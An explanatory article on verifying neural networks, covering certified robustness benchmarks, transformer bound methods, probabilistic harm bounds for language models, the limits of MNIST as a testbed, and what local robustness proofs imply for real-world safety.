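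The teacher and student have the same seven-layer convolutional design, so comparing them shows how much training matters. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, α,β-CROWN proved 98.53% of test images robust for the student. For the teacher, it proved none of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each, although 98.97% of the teacher's test images survived a strong attack. Even if the ten images had been chosen at random, ten failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%, but the difference from the student's rate is still far too large to be chance.

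### Certified accuracy on digits and photographs

The next table gives the results of Melis and colleagues on three datasets, including TinyImageNet, which has photographs in 200 classes. Certified accuracy cannot exceed the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack.

| Images | ε | Teacher's ordinary accuracy | Student's ordinary accuracy | Student survives AutoAttack | Student's certified accuracy |
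|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

Verification on digits has improved greatly since 2017. The share of images without a proof is about two thirds lower than in Tjeng and colleagues' results at ε = 0.1, and about three quarters lower at ε = 0.3. Certified training also barely reduces ordinary accuracy on digits, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's ordinary accuracy is almost 20 percentage points below its teacher's.

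The gap is wider than it looks, because networks trained on digits keep far more of their accuracy even under far larger changes. An MNIST radius of 0.3 is about 38 times as large as 2/255 and 76 times as large as 1/255.

MNIST results also show little of the difference between training methods. Pure interval-based training certifies 98.26% of digits at ε = 0.1, only 0.27 points less than the newer method. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the newer method gains about 9 points, and on TinyImageNet about 8. A researcher who tested only on digits might have dropped the idea. The gain can be small on photographs too, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it is only about half a point.

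Konstantin Kaulen built the competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark from six networks with similar results. Before choosing the instances, he ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
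| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, large gains in certified accuracy will have to come from better networks, because even a perfect verifier could raise the standard network's certified accuracy by at most 1.34 points, to 36.83%. The network misclassifies about 43% of the images before anyone alters them, and verification showed that small changes can make it misclassify another 20%.

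At 2/255 the verifier matters much more. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every undecided image were robust, it would reach 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the standard network. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but nobody can currently tell. Trying to verify its 1,433 undecided images alone took almost 400 hours. Ladner and colleagues describe this verification time as a major bottleneck for research on certified networks.

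A network can be designed so that verifying it requires no search. In SortNet, which Melis and colleagues include for comparison, no output score can change by more than the largest change to any input. If the correct class leads by more than 2ε, changing each input by up to ε cannot alter the prediction, so running the network once is enough to prove robustness for that image. SortNet has the best certified accuracy in the comparison on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 40.39%. It reaches only 18.18% on TinyImageNet, so a network that is easy to verify is not necessarily accurate.

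### Why transformers are harder to bound

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, divide their input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. In an attention layer, each token gathers information from the others. The network multiplies a list of numbers for one token by a list for another to get a score s, and the softmax function turns a token's K scores into weights that add up to 1:

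aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

Both steps are difficult for a verifier to analyze. The scores contain products of two values that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights. The softmax then makes each of its outputs depend on all the scores.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to reuse methods for ReLUs on the products. Suppose q and k both lie between 0 and 2. Then qk can never exceed 2q or 2k. The smaller of these two limits is the better one, but it bends where q = k, and bound propagation needs a flat limit. The bend can be written with a ReLU:

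min(2q, 2k) = 2q − max(0, 2q − 2k)

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line, as CROWN does, gives

qk ≤ 2(1 − α)q + 2αk, for any α from 0 to 1

Liu and colleagues adjust α by gradient steps, much as α-CROWN does, whereas the best earlier method always used α = 0. They tested their method on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. The gain was small with one layer, but with six layers the method could prove robustness at radii up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could. The proofs cover whole networks, but each applies only to changes in the numbers that represent one word in one sentence. The networks also only classify text and do not write it.

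Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, show how to find the exact minimum of a weighted sum of softmax outputs, c₁a₁ + … + c_K a_K, when a verifier knows only a lower and an upper bound for each score. They prove that the minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its range. Once the coefficients c are sorted, the scores with the smallest coefficients take their upper bounds and the rest take their lower bounds, so the verifier only has to find where to switch.

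Take three tokens with coefficients 0, 1 and 4, and let exp(s) lie between 1 and 2 for each. There are four candidates:

| Scores at their upper bound | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| None | (0 + 1 + 4)/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| First | (0 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.25 |
| First and second | (0 + 2 + 4)/5 = 1.2 |
| All | (0 + 2 + 8)/6 ≈ 1.67 |

The exact minimum is 1.2. With 49 tokens, the method checks 50 candidates in place of about 560 trillion combinations.

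No sound method can get a better bound from the score ranges alone, but this limit applies to only one step of the calculation. The scores depend on the same pixels, so they usually cannot all reach their worst values together. A verifier that tracks this dependence can get a better bound.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on small attention models that read MNIST digits in patches. On a model that only distinguishes 0 from 1, with 16 patches and ε = 0.03, it raised the share of correctly classified images proven robust from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share at ε = 0.02 rose from 3.3% to only 12.9%. The certified convolutional network reached 98.53% at ε = 0.1. Differences in training probably account for part of this gap, but verifying attention models on ten-class MNIST is clearly still an unsolved problem.

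### Proofs about parts of language models

Researchers working at the scale of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, have mostly tried to verify what happens inside the network. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study attention heads, the attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer. They ask whether a head keeps giving its highest weight to the same token under every small change to the numbers that represent the text.

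Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, as both detecting repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 60 sentences that repeat a name. At a radius of 0.0005, they could certify head 0.10 on all 60 and head 0.1 on only one. Head 0.10 does the job much more reliably under small changes. A failed certificate does not prove that a head is unstable, although head 0.1 attended to the expected token in only 36 of the sentences even before any changes.

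The radius of such a certificate is too small to include a sentence with even one word replaced. Zhang and colleagues calculate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The certified set consists almost entirely of lists of numbers that no text would produce.

The certificates for the first layer are mathematical proofs. For deeper layers and whole models, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation and has to bound the error. A strict bound exists, but the reported results use an estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 for the small model BERT-tiny and 2 for GPT-2. Sampling can miss the worst error, so the results for deeper layers are better described as strong evidence, although the paper calls all its results sound. Zhang and colleagues looked for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none.

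On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while sampling and attacks failed to break 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verification to check how closely a stand-in network matches the language model layer it imitates. Researchers often use stand-ins to explain a model because people can label their neurons. The explanation is only useful if the stand-in stays close to the real layer, including when someone rewords the input sentence. Ladner and Althoff run the stand-in and the real layer on the same set of internal values, subtract one output from the other and use a verifier to bound the difference. Existing verifiers can handle this because the two networks and the subtraction together form one ordinary network.

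They applied this to every layer of GPT-2, and to single layers of models as large as Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. Retraining a stand-in at layer 6 of GPT-2 with verification in mind reduced the proved difference by about 90%. Yet of the 20 most active features for a sentence, there were only two or three that the verifier could guarantee would stay in the top 20. Part of the reason may be the model itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases.

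These proofs start in the middle of the model. Ladner and Althoff run reworded sentences through the network, record the values that reach each layer, and build a set around them. They do not prove that every permitted sentence produces values inside that set. A proof covering the whole model would have to show that all the outputs of each block of layers fall within the set assumed for the next block. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the set is still about five times too small for this. Verifying one block at a time would at least avoid a single calculation over the entire model, and developers could retrain the blocks whose outputs fall outside the next set.

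The remaining gap in size is very large. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 2,800 times as many as GPT-2 medium, and the largest open-weight models available in 2026 are at least as big. The ratio is only a rough guide to how much harder these models are to verify, because parameter counts predict difficulty poorly. The small size of the certified input sets may be the harder problem, because a proof about a trillion-parameter model would be of little use if it did not cover a change of one word.

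### Bounds on probability instead of proofs

Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee so they can analyze larger models. NNV, one of the competition's verifiers, has a mode based on conformal inference. It draws random inputs from the permitted set, runs the network on each, and uses the outputs to build a range that should contain the output for a new random input with at least a chosen probability. The computing time depends on how long the network takes to run, not on how many ReLUs are unstable. Tumlin and colleagues have used this mode on large networks that outline regions in lung X-rays, where exact methods fail.

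The guarantee covers random inputs and offers little assurance about deliberately chosen ones. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues fooled a network that withstood random noise, and a network like that could easily pass a probabilistic check. The guarantee may be good enough for ordinary sensor noise if the samples resemble the real noise, but it does not protect against an attacker.

Language models add another kind of chance because they usually pick each token at random, according to calculated probabilities. The same prompt can produce a thousand harmless answers and then a harmful one. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) try to bound the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, using a separate classifier to label answers as harmful or not.

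The simplest approach is to generate n answers and count. If none is harmful, a standard statistical method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives an upper limit of

p ≤ 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n)

with confidence 1 − δ. For 99% confidence and 1,000 harmless answers, the limit is about 0.53%. Showing that p is below one in a million would take about 5.3 million answers without a single harmful one. The method also gives a lower limit of zero until a harmful answer turns up, so it cannot distinguish a very rare danger from none.

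Nazeri and colleagues get a better lower limit on p by searching the tree of possible answers. Suppose the model starts its answer with a certain word with probability 0.01, then continues with a harmful phrase with probability 0.2. That branch alone means p is at least 0.002. The search adds up the probabilities of the separate harmful branches it finds. To find them faster, it compares the model's internal values for harmful and harmless answers and steers towards the harmful ones. Steering affects only which branches the search explores. Each branch still counts with its original probability, so the limit remains valid even if poor steering makes it weaker.

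This lower limit is certain if we accept the classifier's judgments and assume that an answer that becomes harmful stays harmful whatever follows. It can prove that a model is dangerous on a prompt, but not that it is safe. Evidence of safety has to come from the upper limit, which is statistical and applies only to the exact prompt and settings tested. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. In one example, the same prompt produced no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0.

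## Which findings about MNIST classifiers hold for other images?

Findings about a classifier's robustness on MNIST often don't hold for photographs. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a network can undo small changes to them before it classifies the image. Findings about which of two networks is more accurate, or about how training behaves, have held more often, with some exceptions.

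### What is unusual about the digits

An MNIST image is a white stroke on a black background, with greys mainly along the edges of the stroke. A fully black or fully white pixel can change in only one direction, while a mid-grey pixel can change in both. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, calculated the total room for change at the usual attack radii. Their figures are equivalent to about 64 of a digit's 784 pixels being free to change in both directions, compared with about 2,990 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. The larger radius used for digits exaggerates the difference somewhat.

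MNIST's makers also scaled and centred every digit, and small errors in centring affect accuracy. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error in the original processing left the digits half a pixel off centre on average. Networks trained on correctly centred digits did substantially worse on the standard test set.

Simple models do well on such tidy images. *Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) reports that logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, reaches 94% accuracy on MNIST. Zalando Research, which made Fashion-MNIST as a harder replacement, pointed out that a single pixel can distinguish most pairs of digits quite well. This is a popular illustration of how easy MNIST is, but it is misleading because a single pixel works even better on the clothes in Fashion-MNIST. *Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021) found that one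 pixel separated 33 of the 45 pairs of clothing classes with at least 90% accuracy, but only 15 of the 45 pairs of digits.

### How a threshold protects a digit

Suppose a network begins by rounding every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. The table shows what this step does to four pixels.

| Pixel | Original value | Allowed change | Possible values | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
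| Digit, background | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.32 | Always 0 |
| Digit, middle of a stroke | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.65 to 1 | Always 1 |
| Digit, edge of a stroke | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 0 or 1 |
| Photograph | 0.49 | 8/255 | 0.46 to 0.52 | 0 or 1 |

Rounding removes any change below 0.5 to a pixel that starts at 0 or 1, so even at a radius of 0.3 an attacker can affect only the few grey pixels along the edges of a digit. In a photograph, a change of 8/255 can change how any value near 0.5 is rounded. Rounding a photograph also destroys useful information. When Ding and colleagues rounded all the colour values in CIFAR-10 to 0 or 1, ordinary accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.3%.

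A network can build a close copy of this threshold from two ReLUs per pixel:

t(x) = max(0, 10x − 4.5) − max(0, 10x − 5.5)

The function t, computed with two ReLUs, is 0 for x up to 0.45 and 1 for x from 0.55. Both ReLUs are on over the stroke pixel's whole range, so t is exactly 1 there, and both are off over the background pixel's range, so t is 0. Since neither pixel makes a ReLU unstable, a verifier doesn't need to approximate either ReLU. Nearly binary pixels can therefore make a network easier to verify as well as harder to attack.

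In 2017, the best MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept over 89% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.3. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% at 8/255, about a tenth of that radius. Network design does not seem to explain the gap. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared three designs trained on both datasets, and each was more robust when trained on MNIST.

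### What a robust digit classifier had learned

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, examined whether the network of Mądry and colleagues had learned the shapes of digits or something closer to a threshold. They applied many attacks to each image and recorded the smallest change that fooled the network. They measured the size of a change by the largest difference in any pixel, by Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) and by the number of pixels changed.

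They ran the same attacks on an ordinary convolutional network, one that received only rounded pixels, and their own model, ABS. The three middle columns give medians.

| Network | Largest pixel change | Euclidean distance | Pixels changed | Accuracy at radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.08 | 1.1 | 9 | 0% |
| Ordinary, with rounding | 0.34 | 0.9 | 11 | 64% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 0.34 | 1.4 | 4 | 88% |
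| ABS | 0.23 | 2.3 | 22 | 8% |
| ABS, with rounding | 0.44 | 1.3 | 36 | 77% |

Rounding alone raised the median pixel change needed to fool an ordinary network from 0.08 to 0.34, which matched the median for the network trained on attacks. Schott and colleagues conclude that the training achieved little more than rounding does. That goes a bit too far, because at the radius of 0.3 used in training, the trained network's accuracy under attack was 88%, compared with 64% for the ordinary network with rounding.

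The other columns support their broader point that this robustness was narrow. Changing four pixels was enough to fool the trained network on a typical digit, compared with nine for the ordinary network. Schott and colleagues also adjusted random noise until the trained network classified it as a 1 with at least 90% confidence, and the resulting images were unrecognisable. *MNIST-C* (2019), a set of corrupted digits, likewise exposed failures that adversarial robustness scores had not revealed.

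ABS trains a separate variational autoencoder for each digit, searches each one's latent space for the best match to an image, and picks the digit whose autoencoder explains the image best. The changes that fooled it often made a digit look partly like another digit, so a person could understand the mistake. But in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, Schott and colleagues reached only 54% accuracy, even without an attack. So although ABS seemed to have learned more about digits, it was harder to transfer to photographs than training on PGD attacks, which at least produces a usable classifier there.

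### Changing the pixels but not the task

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show how much the pixel values matter. Ding and colleagues isolated this factor by altering the images while keeping them recognisable, then training new networks on each version. They smoothed digits to create more greys. They also pushed the colour values in CIFAR-10 towards 0 and 1 with the formula

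x′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 nothing changes. At p = 4 a value of 0.6 becomes 0.72, and at p = 16 it becomes 0.91.

The next table shows accuracy on unmodified images after standard training, and accuracy under PGD attack after training on PGD attacks. The attack radius was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Images | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
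| Digits, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Digits, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| Digits, heavily smoothed | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.4% |

Ordinary accuracy barely changed, but accuracy under attack changed by 15 percentage points on digits and 36 on photographs. Attacks give only upper limits on robust accuracy, but Ding and colleagues also found a large effect with proofs. With a certified training method, they proved 97.00% of rounded digits robust and only 62.30% of the original ones. Part of that gap reflects the training method, since *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports a network with a certified accuracy of at least 93.32% on the original digits.

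Ding and colleagues tested two possible explanations. Pixel values near 0 and 1 leave an attacker less room to change them, but letting the attack go beyond the valid range hardly changed the results. Pushing values toward 0 and 1 also increases the distance between classes, so they reduced the contrast of the rounded digits until the classes were as close together as in a smoothed set. Attacks still failed on 98.5% of the rounded digits, compared with 89.6% of the smoothed ones.

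They did not settle on an explanation, but a threshold would account for this last result. The lower-contrast digits had pixel values of about 0.1 and 0.9. A change of 0.3 leaves the dark pixels below 0.41 and the light ones above 0.59, so a threshold at 0.5 still separates them.

One dataset can also be harder to classify than another but easier to train a robust classifier on. Ding and colleagues compared Fashion-MNIST with a version that showed only the edges of the clothes. Ordinary accuracy was lower on the edge images (88.3% against 92.7%), but accuracy under attack was much higher (86.6% against 65.3%). A harder dataset than MNIST is therefore not necessarily a better test of robustness, so they recommend looking for one that is "harder in the right way". They also brightened or darkened CIFAR-10 and retrained, and found that robustness varied widely while ordinary accuracy stayed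 almost the same.

### Choosing datasets and radii

Defences that looked effective on MNIST have often failed on colour photographs, so *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) advises researchers to evaluate on more than MNIST. It recommends CIFAR as a reasonable next step, and harder datasets such as ImageNet as defences improve.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add that the radius and the way of measuring changes should suit the task. People can often still read an MNIST digit after noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, so using the same radius on both datasets would not make the comparison fair.

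Researchers can test an attack by increasing the radius until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image grey, so if a classifier still appears to do better than guessing, the attack isn't working properly. Researchers should also check the number of attack steps on each dataset. If doubling it fools the network more often, the original number was too small. Reusing the 40 steps common on MNIST could lead a researcher to overestimate robustness on other datasets.

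### Has everyone overfitted the same test digits?

Researchers have used the same 10,000 test digits since the 1990s. They may have kept methods that happened to suit those images, which would make published accuracies too high even for other digits. Yadav and Bottou could test this because they had rebuilt the 50,000 lost test digits, which nobody had used to choose a method. They trained a range of classifiers on MNIST and compared their error rates on the two sets:

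| Classifier | Error on the usual test digits | Error on the recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| One hidden layer, 800 neurons | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best combination of networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every classifier had a higher error rate on the recovered digits, but by less than half a percentage point. Overuse of the usual test set may not explain the whole difference, since just 48 people wrote the cleaner half of that set. In the table's ranking, only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swap places, and their scores are too close to say which is better.

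Comparisons hold up better than individual scores because both classifiers face the same images. Suppose classifier A misreads 40 digits that B gets right, and B misreads 10 that A gets right. Only these 50 digits affect the comparison. Yadav and Bottou use the test

n_A − n_B ≥ z √(n_A + n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of digits that only A or only B misreads, and z is about 1.7 for 95% confidence. Here the left side is 30 and the right side is about 12, so B is clearly better. The conclusion would survive a correction for as many as 4,545 such comparisons on the same test set. By contrast, if A's error rate is 2%, the uncertainty in that figure grows to half a percentage point in either direction after only 50 experiments.

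This finding seems to hold for other images. Earlier researchers had collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and seen the same pattern of lower scores and a mostly stable ranking. They could not rule out that their new images were harder. MNIST provided a better-controlled experiment because the lost digits came from the same original collection as the familiar ones. However, a stable ranking on new digits does not guarantee a stable ranking on photographs, and Yadav and Bottou consider a change in the kind of data far more dangerous than overuse of a test set.

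### What even smaller data can show

Greydanus built a much smaller dataset, MNIST-1D, that separates different kinds of network better than MNIST does, so MNIST's problems do not come from its small size. Each MNIST-1D example is a sequence of 40 numbers, made by randomly shifting, stretching and distorting one of ten digit-like curves. The standard set has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

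| Classifier | MNIST | MNIST-1D | MNIST-1D, positions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94% | 32% | 32% |
| Fully connected network | Over 99% | 68% | 68% |
| Convolutional network | Over 99% | 94% | 56% |

Convolutional networks can find a curve wherever it appears, but they lose this advantage if the 40 input positions are shuffled in the same way for every example. MNIST digits are already centred, so a fully connected network does almost as well as a convolutional one. Verification papers that use fully connected digit classifiers depend on this centring.

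Greydanus reproduced several effects known from larger networks, including the lottery ticket effect, in which a small part of a network, reset to its initial weights and retrained alone, matches or beats the full network. With only 8% of the weights, the small network still did well when he reversed every sequence, but lost much more of its advantage when he shuffled the positions. The remaining connections seem to work partly by linking neighbouring positions. He wanted to see whether the same is true of large networks, but had not tested it.

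Another is double descent, in which test error can rise as a network nears the size at which it just manages to fit the training data, then fall as the network grows further. With 4,000 examples and ten classes, Greydanus found that this size was about 40,000 parameters for one common loss function and 4,000 for another. *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D*, a later version of the paper by Greydanus and Dmitry Kobak, adds guillotine regularization, in which removing the last layers of a network trained without labels makes the remaining layers more useful for other tasks. Most of these experiments take minutes to run.

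Other results did not transfer. Greydanus used MNIST-1D to learn a new activation function, which clearly beat ReLU on that dataset but was only average on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Pooling, which summarises neighbouring values, helped when there was little training data but not when there was plenty, so testing it on a small dataset could lead to the wrong choice for a large one.

Greydanus also points out that dropout, the Adam training method and generative adversarial networks all began with MNIST experiments. These examples are good evidence that useful ideas can start on digits, but they do not show how often success on digits predicts success on other data, because they leave out ideas that worked on MNIST and then failed elsewhere.

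### When a failure on digits counts

Many researchers use MNIST to screen ideas. *Omniscaling to MNIST*, a forum post about choosing AI safety projects, describes a mindset in which a machine learning idea is not good if it fails on MNIST, but might be if it works there. The post calls this mindset flawed but helpful.

For a claim about every case, such as the claim that a verifier is sound, the rule is simple logic, because one failure on a small network refutes it. Most claims are less strict, and then the strength of the evidence depends on how often good and bad methods pass the test:

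odds after the result = odds before × P(result | method works on photographs) / P(result | it does not)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new defence has a 30% chance of working on photographs, that 95% of defences that work on photographs also work on digits, and that 70% of those that fail on photographs still work on digits. Success on digits then raises the defence's chance of working on photographs to only 37%, while failure lowers it to 7%. Failure on digits is plausibly more informative than success for real defences too, because nearly binary pixels make robustness unusually easy to achieve on MNIST.

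The rule doesn't hold when good methods also fail often on small cases. If only 70% of the defences that work on photographs also worked on digits, neither success nor failure on digits would change the odds. Using a small network can cause such failures. Ding and colleagues trained a LeNet-5 with an eighth of the usual channels on moderately smoothed digits. Its ordinary accuracy was 98.4%, close to the full-size network's 99.1%. But after training on attacks, its accuracy under attack was only 59.3%, compared with 87.6% for the full-size network. Someone who tried only the small network might have blamed the training method.

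Digits can also leave no room for improvement, which hides a good method's advantage. For instance, the certified training method of Melis and colleagues gained far more on some photographs than on digits. A method may also suit photographs better, as the diffusion-based test generators did. In both cases, a weak result on MNIST is little reason to abandon the method.

One example is enough to prove that something can happen, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it can't. The adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues found on digits, for instance, proved that an accurate network can have this weakness. Carlini and colleagues reason similarly about attacks. A network that resists small pixel changes may still fail against more realistic attacks, but they think a network that cannot resist small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against both.

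## What does a verified digit classifier tell us about safety?

A proof of local robustness establishes that a network keeps its label near certain images, which is a long way from showing that a system is safe to use. Suppose a bank wants a digit classifier to read the amounts on cheques, and a verifier has proved the classifier robust at ε = 0.1 around 100 test digits. To conclude that the cheque reader is safe, the bank has to assume that:

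- the proofs are right and apply to the program it will run;
- the 100 digits are like the ones its customers write;
- every image within ε of a 5 really shows a 5;
- small pixel changes are the danger that matters;
- the scanner and the surrounding software do their part.

Bugs and rounding can undermine the first assumption. The others can fail even when the proofs are perfect.

### From 100 digits to the next one

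If a share p of all digits would fail the check, the chance that 100 randomly chosen digits all pass is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. For p = 3%, this is about 0.048. So even if the verifier proves all 100, the share that would fail could still be about 3% at 95% confidence. For n digits the limit is

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A thousand proofs without a failure would lower the limit to 0.3%, and 10,000 would lower it to 0.03%. The bank would need about three million proofs to show that fewer than one digit in a million fails.

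Real networks do not pass verification on every digit, and a cheque has several digits. The best network from Melis and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 98.53% at ε = 0.1. If an amount has five digits and their results are independent, the verifier would prove all five robust on only about 93% of cheques.

The calculation also assumes a random sample of the digits the bank will receive. MNIST's digits came from students and Census employees in the early 1990s, so proofs about them can't set a statistical limit for cheques, however many there are. The underlying difficulty, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, is that in most cases nobody has an exact mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use, so people who write specifications usually approximate them with small regions around known examples.

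A network's accuracy can drop a lot when its inputs come from a different source, even one that looks similar. Ladner and colleagues report that a network trained on German traffic signs correctly classified 96.45% of German signs, but only 88.17% of Belgian signs and 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though the comparison left out sign types missing from the German set. The competition's robustness instances for this network all start from German signs, so proving all of them would not have revealed the drop.

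A new digit also lies outside the sets the verifier has already checked. Two people's 5s usually differ at some pixel by almost the full range from black to white, so hardly any digit on a cheque will be within 0.1 of a test digit. The bank could instead run the verifier on every digit it scans, which would give some protection against tampering. Suppose someone has turned an image x into x′ by changing each pixel by at most ε. If the network is robust at x′, then x is inside the proved set and gets the same label, so the tampering did not change the label. But the correct label for x′ is unknown, so the proof cannot show that the network read the digit correctly.

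Testing a system in use has similar limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on its failure rate is three per million miles. They add that the result holds only while conditions stay the same, and that other drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous cars after getting used to them.

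### When the proof is right and the answer is wrong

An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer but not the digit a person sees. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the opposite, a small change that makes a person see a different digit while the network keeps its original label.

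Tramèr and colleagues' targets included a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. This is an excellent result by the usual measure, since the network that Tjeng and colleagues verified at the same radius in 2017 reached 51%. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within that radius and asked people what they saw. The classifier's labels matched people's on 63% of the digits altered by an automatic method and on six of the 50 altered by hand (12%).

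For example, at ε = 0.4 an attacker can turn black background pixels fairly visible grey. If grey strokes on the left of a 3 close its two loops, a person may read it as an 8. A network that rounds every pixel below 0.5 to black removes those strokes and still classifies the image as a 3. Robust MNIST networks seem to do something close to this rounding, so they can discard strokes that a person would see.

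The verifier correctly proves that the label stays "3" for every image within 0.4 of the original. The error is in the property, which requires that label even for images in this range that don't show a 3.

Better verification cannot resolve this conflict between robustness and accuracy. Let x be an image of a 3, and let x′ be an image within ε of it that people read as an 8. If the network is robust at x, it must label x′ as a 3, so a proof of robustness at x also proves that the network mislabels x′. At ε = 0.5, any image can become flat grey, so the conflict affects every pair of different digits.

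Tramèr and colleagues chose their changes to mislead, so 12% is not an estimate of how often such errors happen by accident. The problem is probably much smaller at ε = 0.1, where a new stroke on a black background would be very faint. But a higher certified accuracy at a large radius can mean that a network ignores more of what people see. A bank should therefore choose ε from the changes its scanner and customers' pens produce, and check that people still read digits changed by that much as the same digits.

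### Properties that state a hazard

Local robustness treats all wrong labels alike. For a bank, reading £9,000 as £1,000 is much worse than reading 9p as 1p, but both are a 9 misread as a 1. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan et al., 2023) distinguishes between checking a system against its specification and checking that it meets its users' needs. Someone can specify pixel robustness without knowing what the digits are for.

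When a network has a few inputs with physical meanings, engineers can write properties that directly describe the danger. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues verified properties of a prototype that uses 45 small networks. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft and the relevant angles and speeds. Its output is either a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict".

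The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote properties for it, including one that requires the network never to report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A proof covers every combination of measurements in the stated ranges, so nobody has to generalise from a sample of situations. A failure is also easier to interpret than a misread digit, because a counterexample describes a particular encounter between two aircraft.

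In the 2026 verification competition, the leading tools proved 139 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances and found counterexamples to the other 47, about a quarter of the total. Not every counterexample would cause a collision. The failures are properties of these prototype networks, which researchers have studied for almost a decade, and better verifiers can only confirm them.

Even proving all 186 instances would not show that the aircraft avoid each other, because each property concerns the advice given at one moment, and avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions. For example, a network could alternate between advising a left turn and a right turn every second. It would satisfy the property about an aircraft ahead because it never reports "clear of conflict", but the aircraft following its advice would keep flying almost straight towards the other one.

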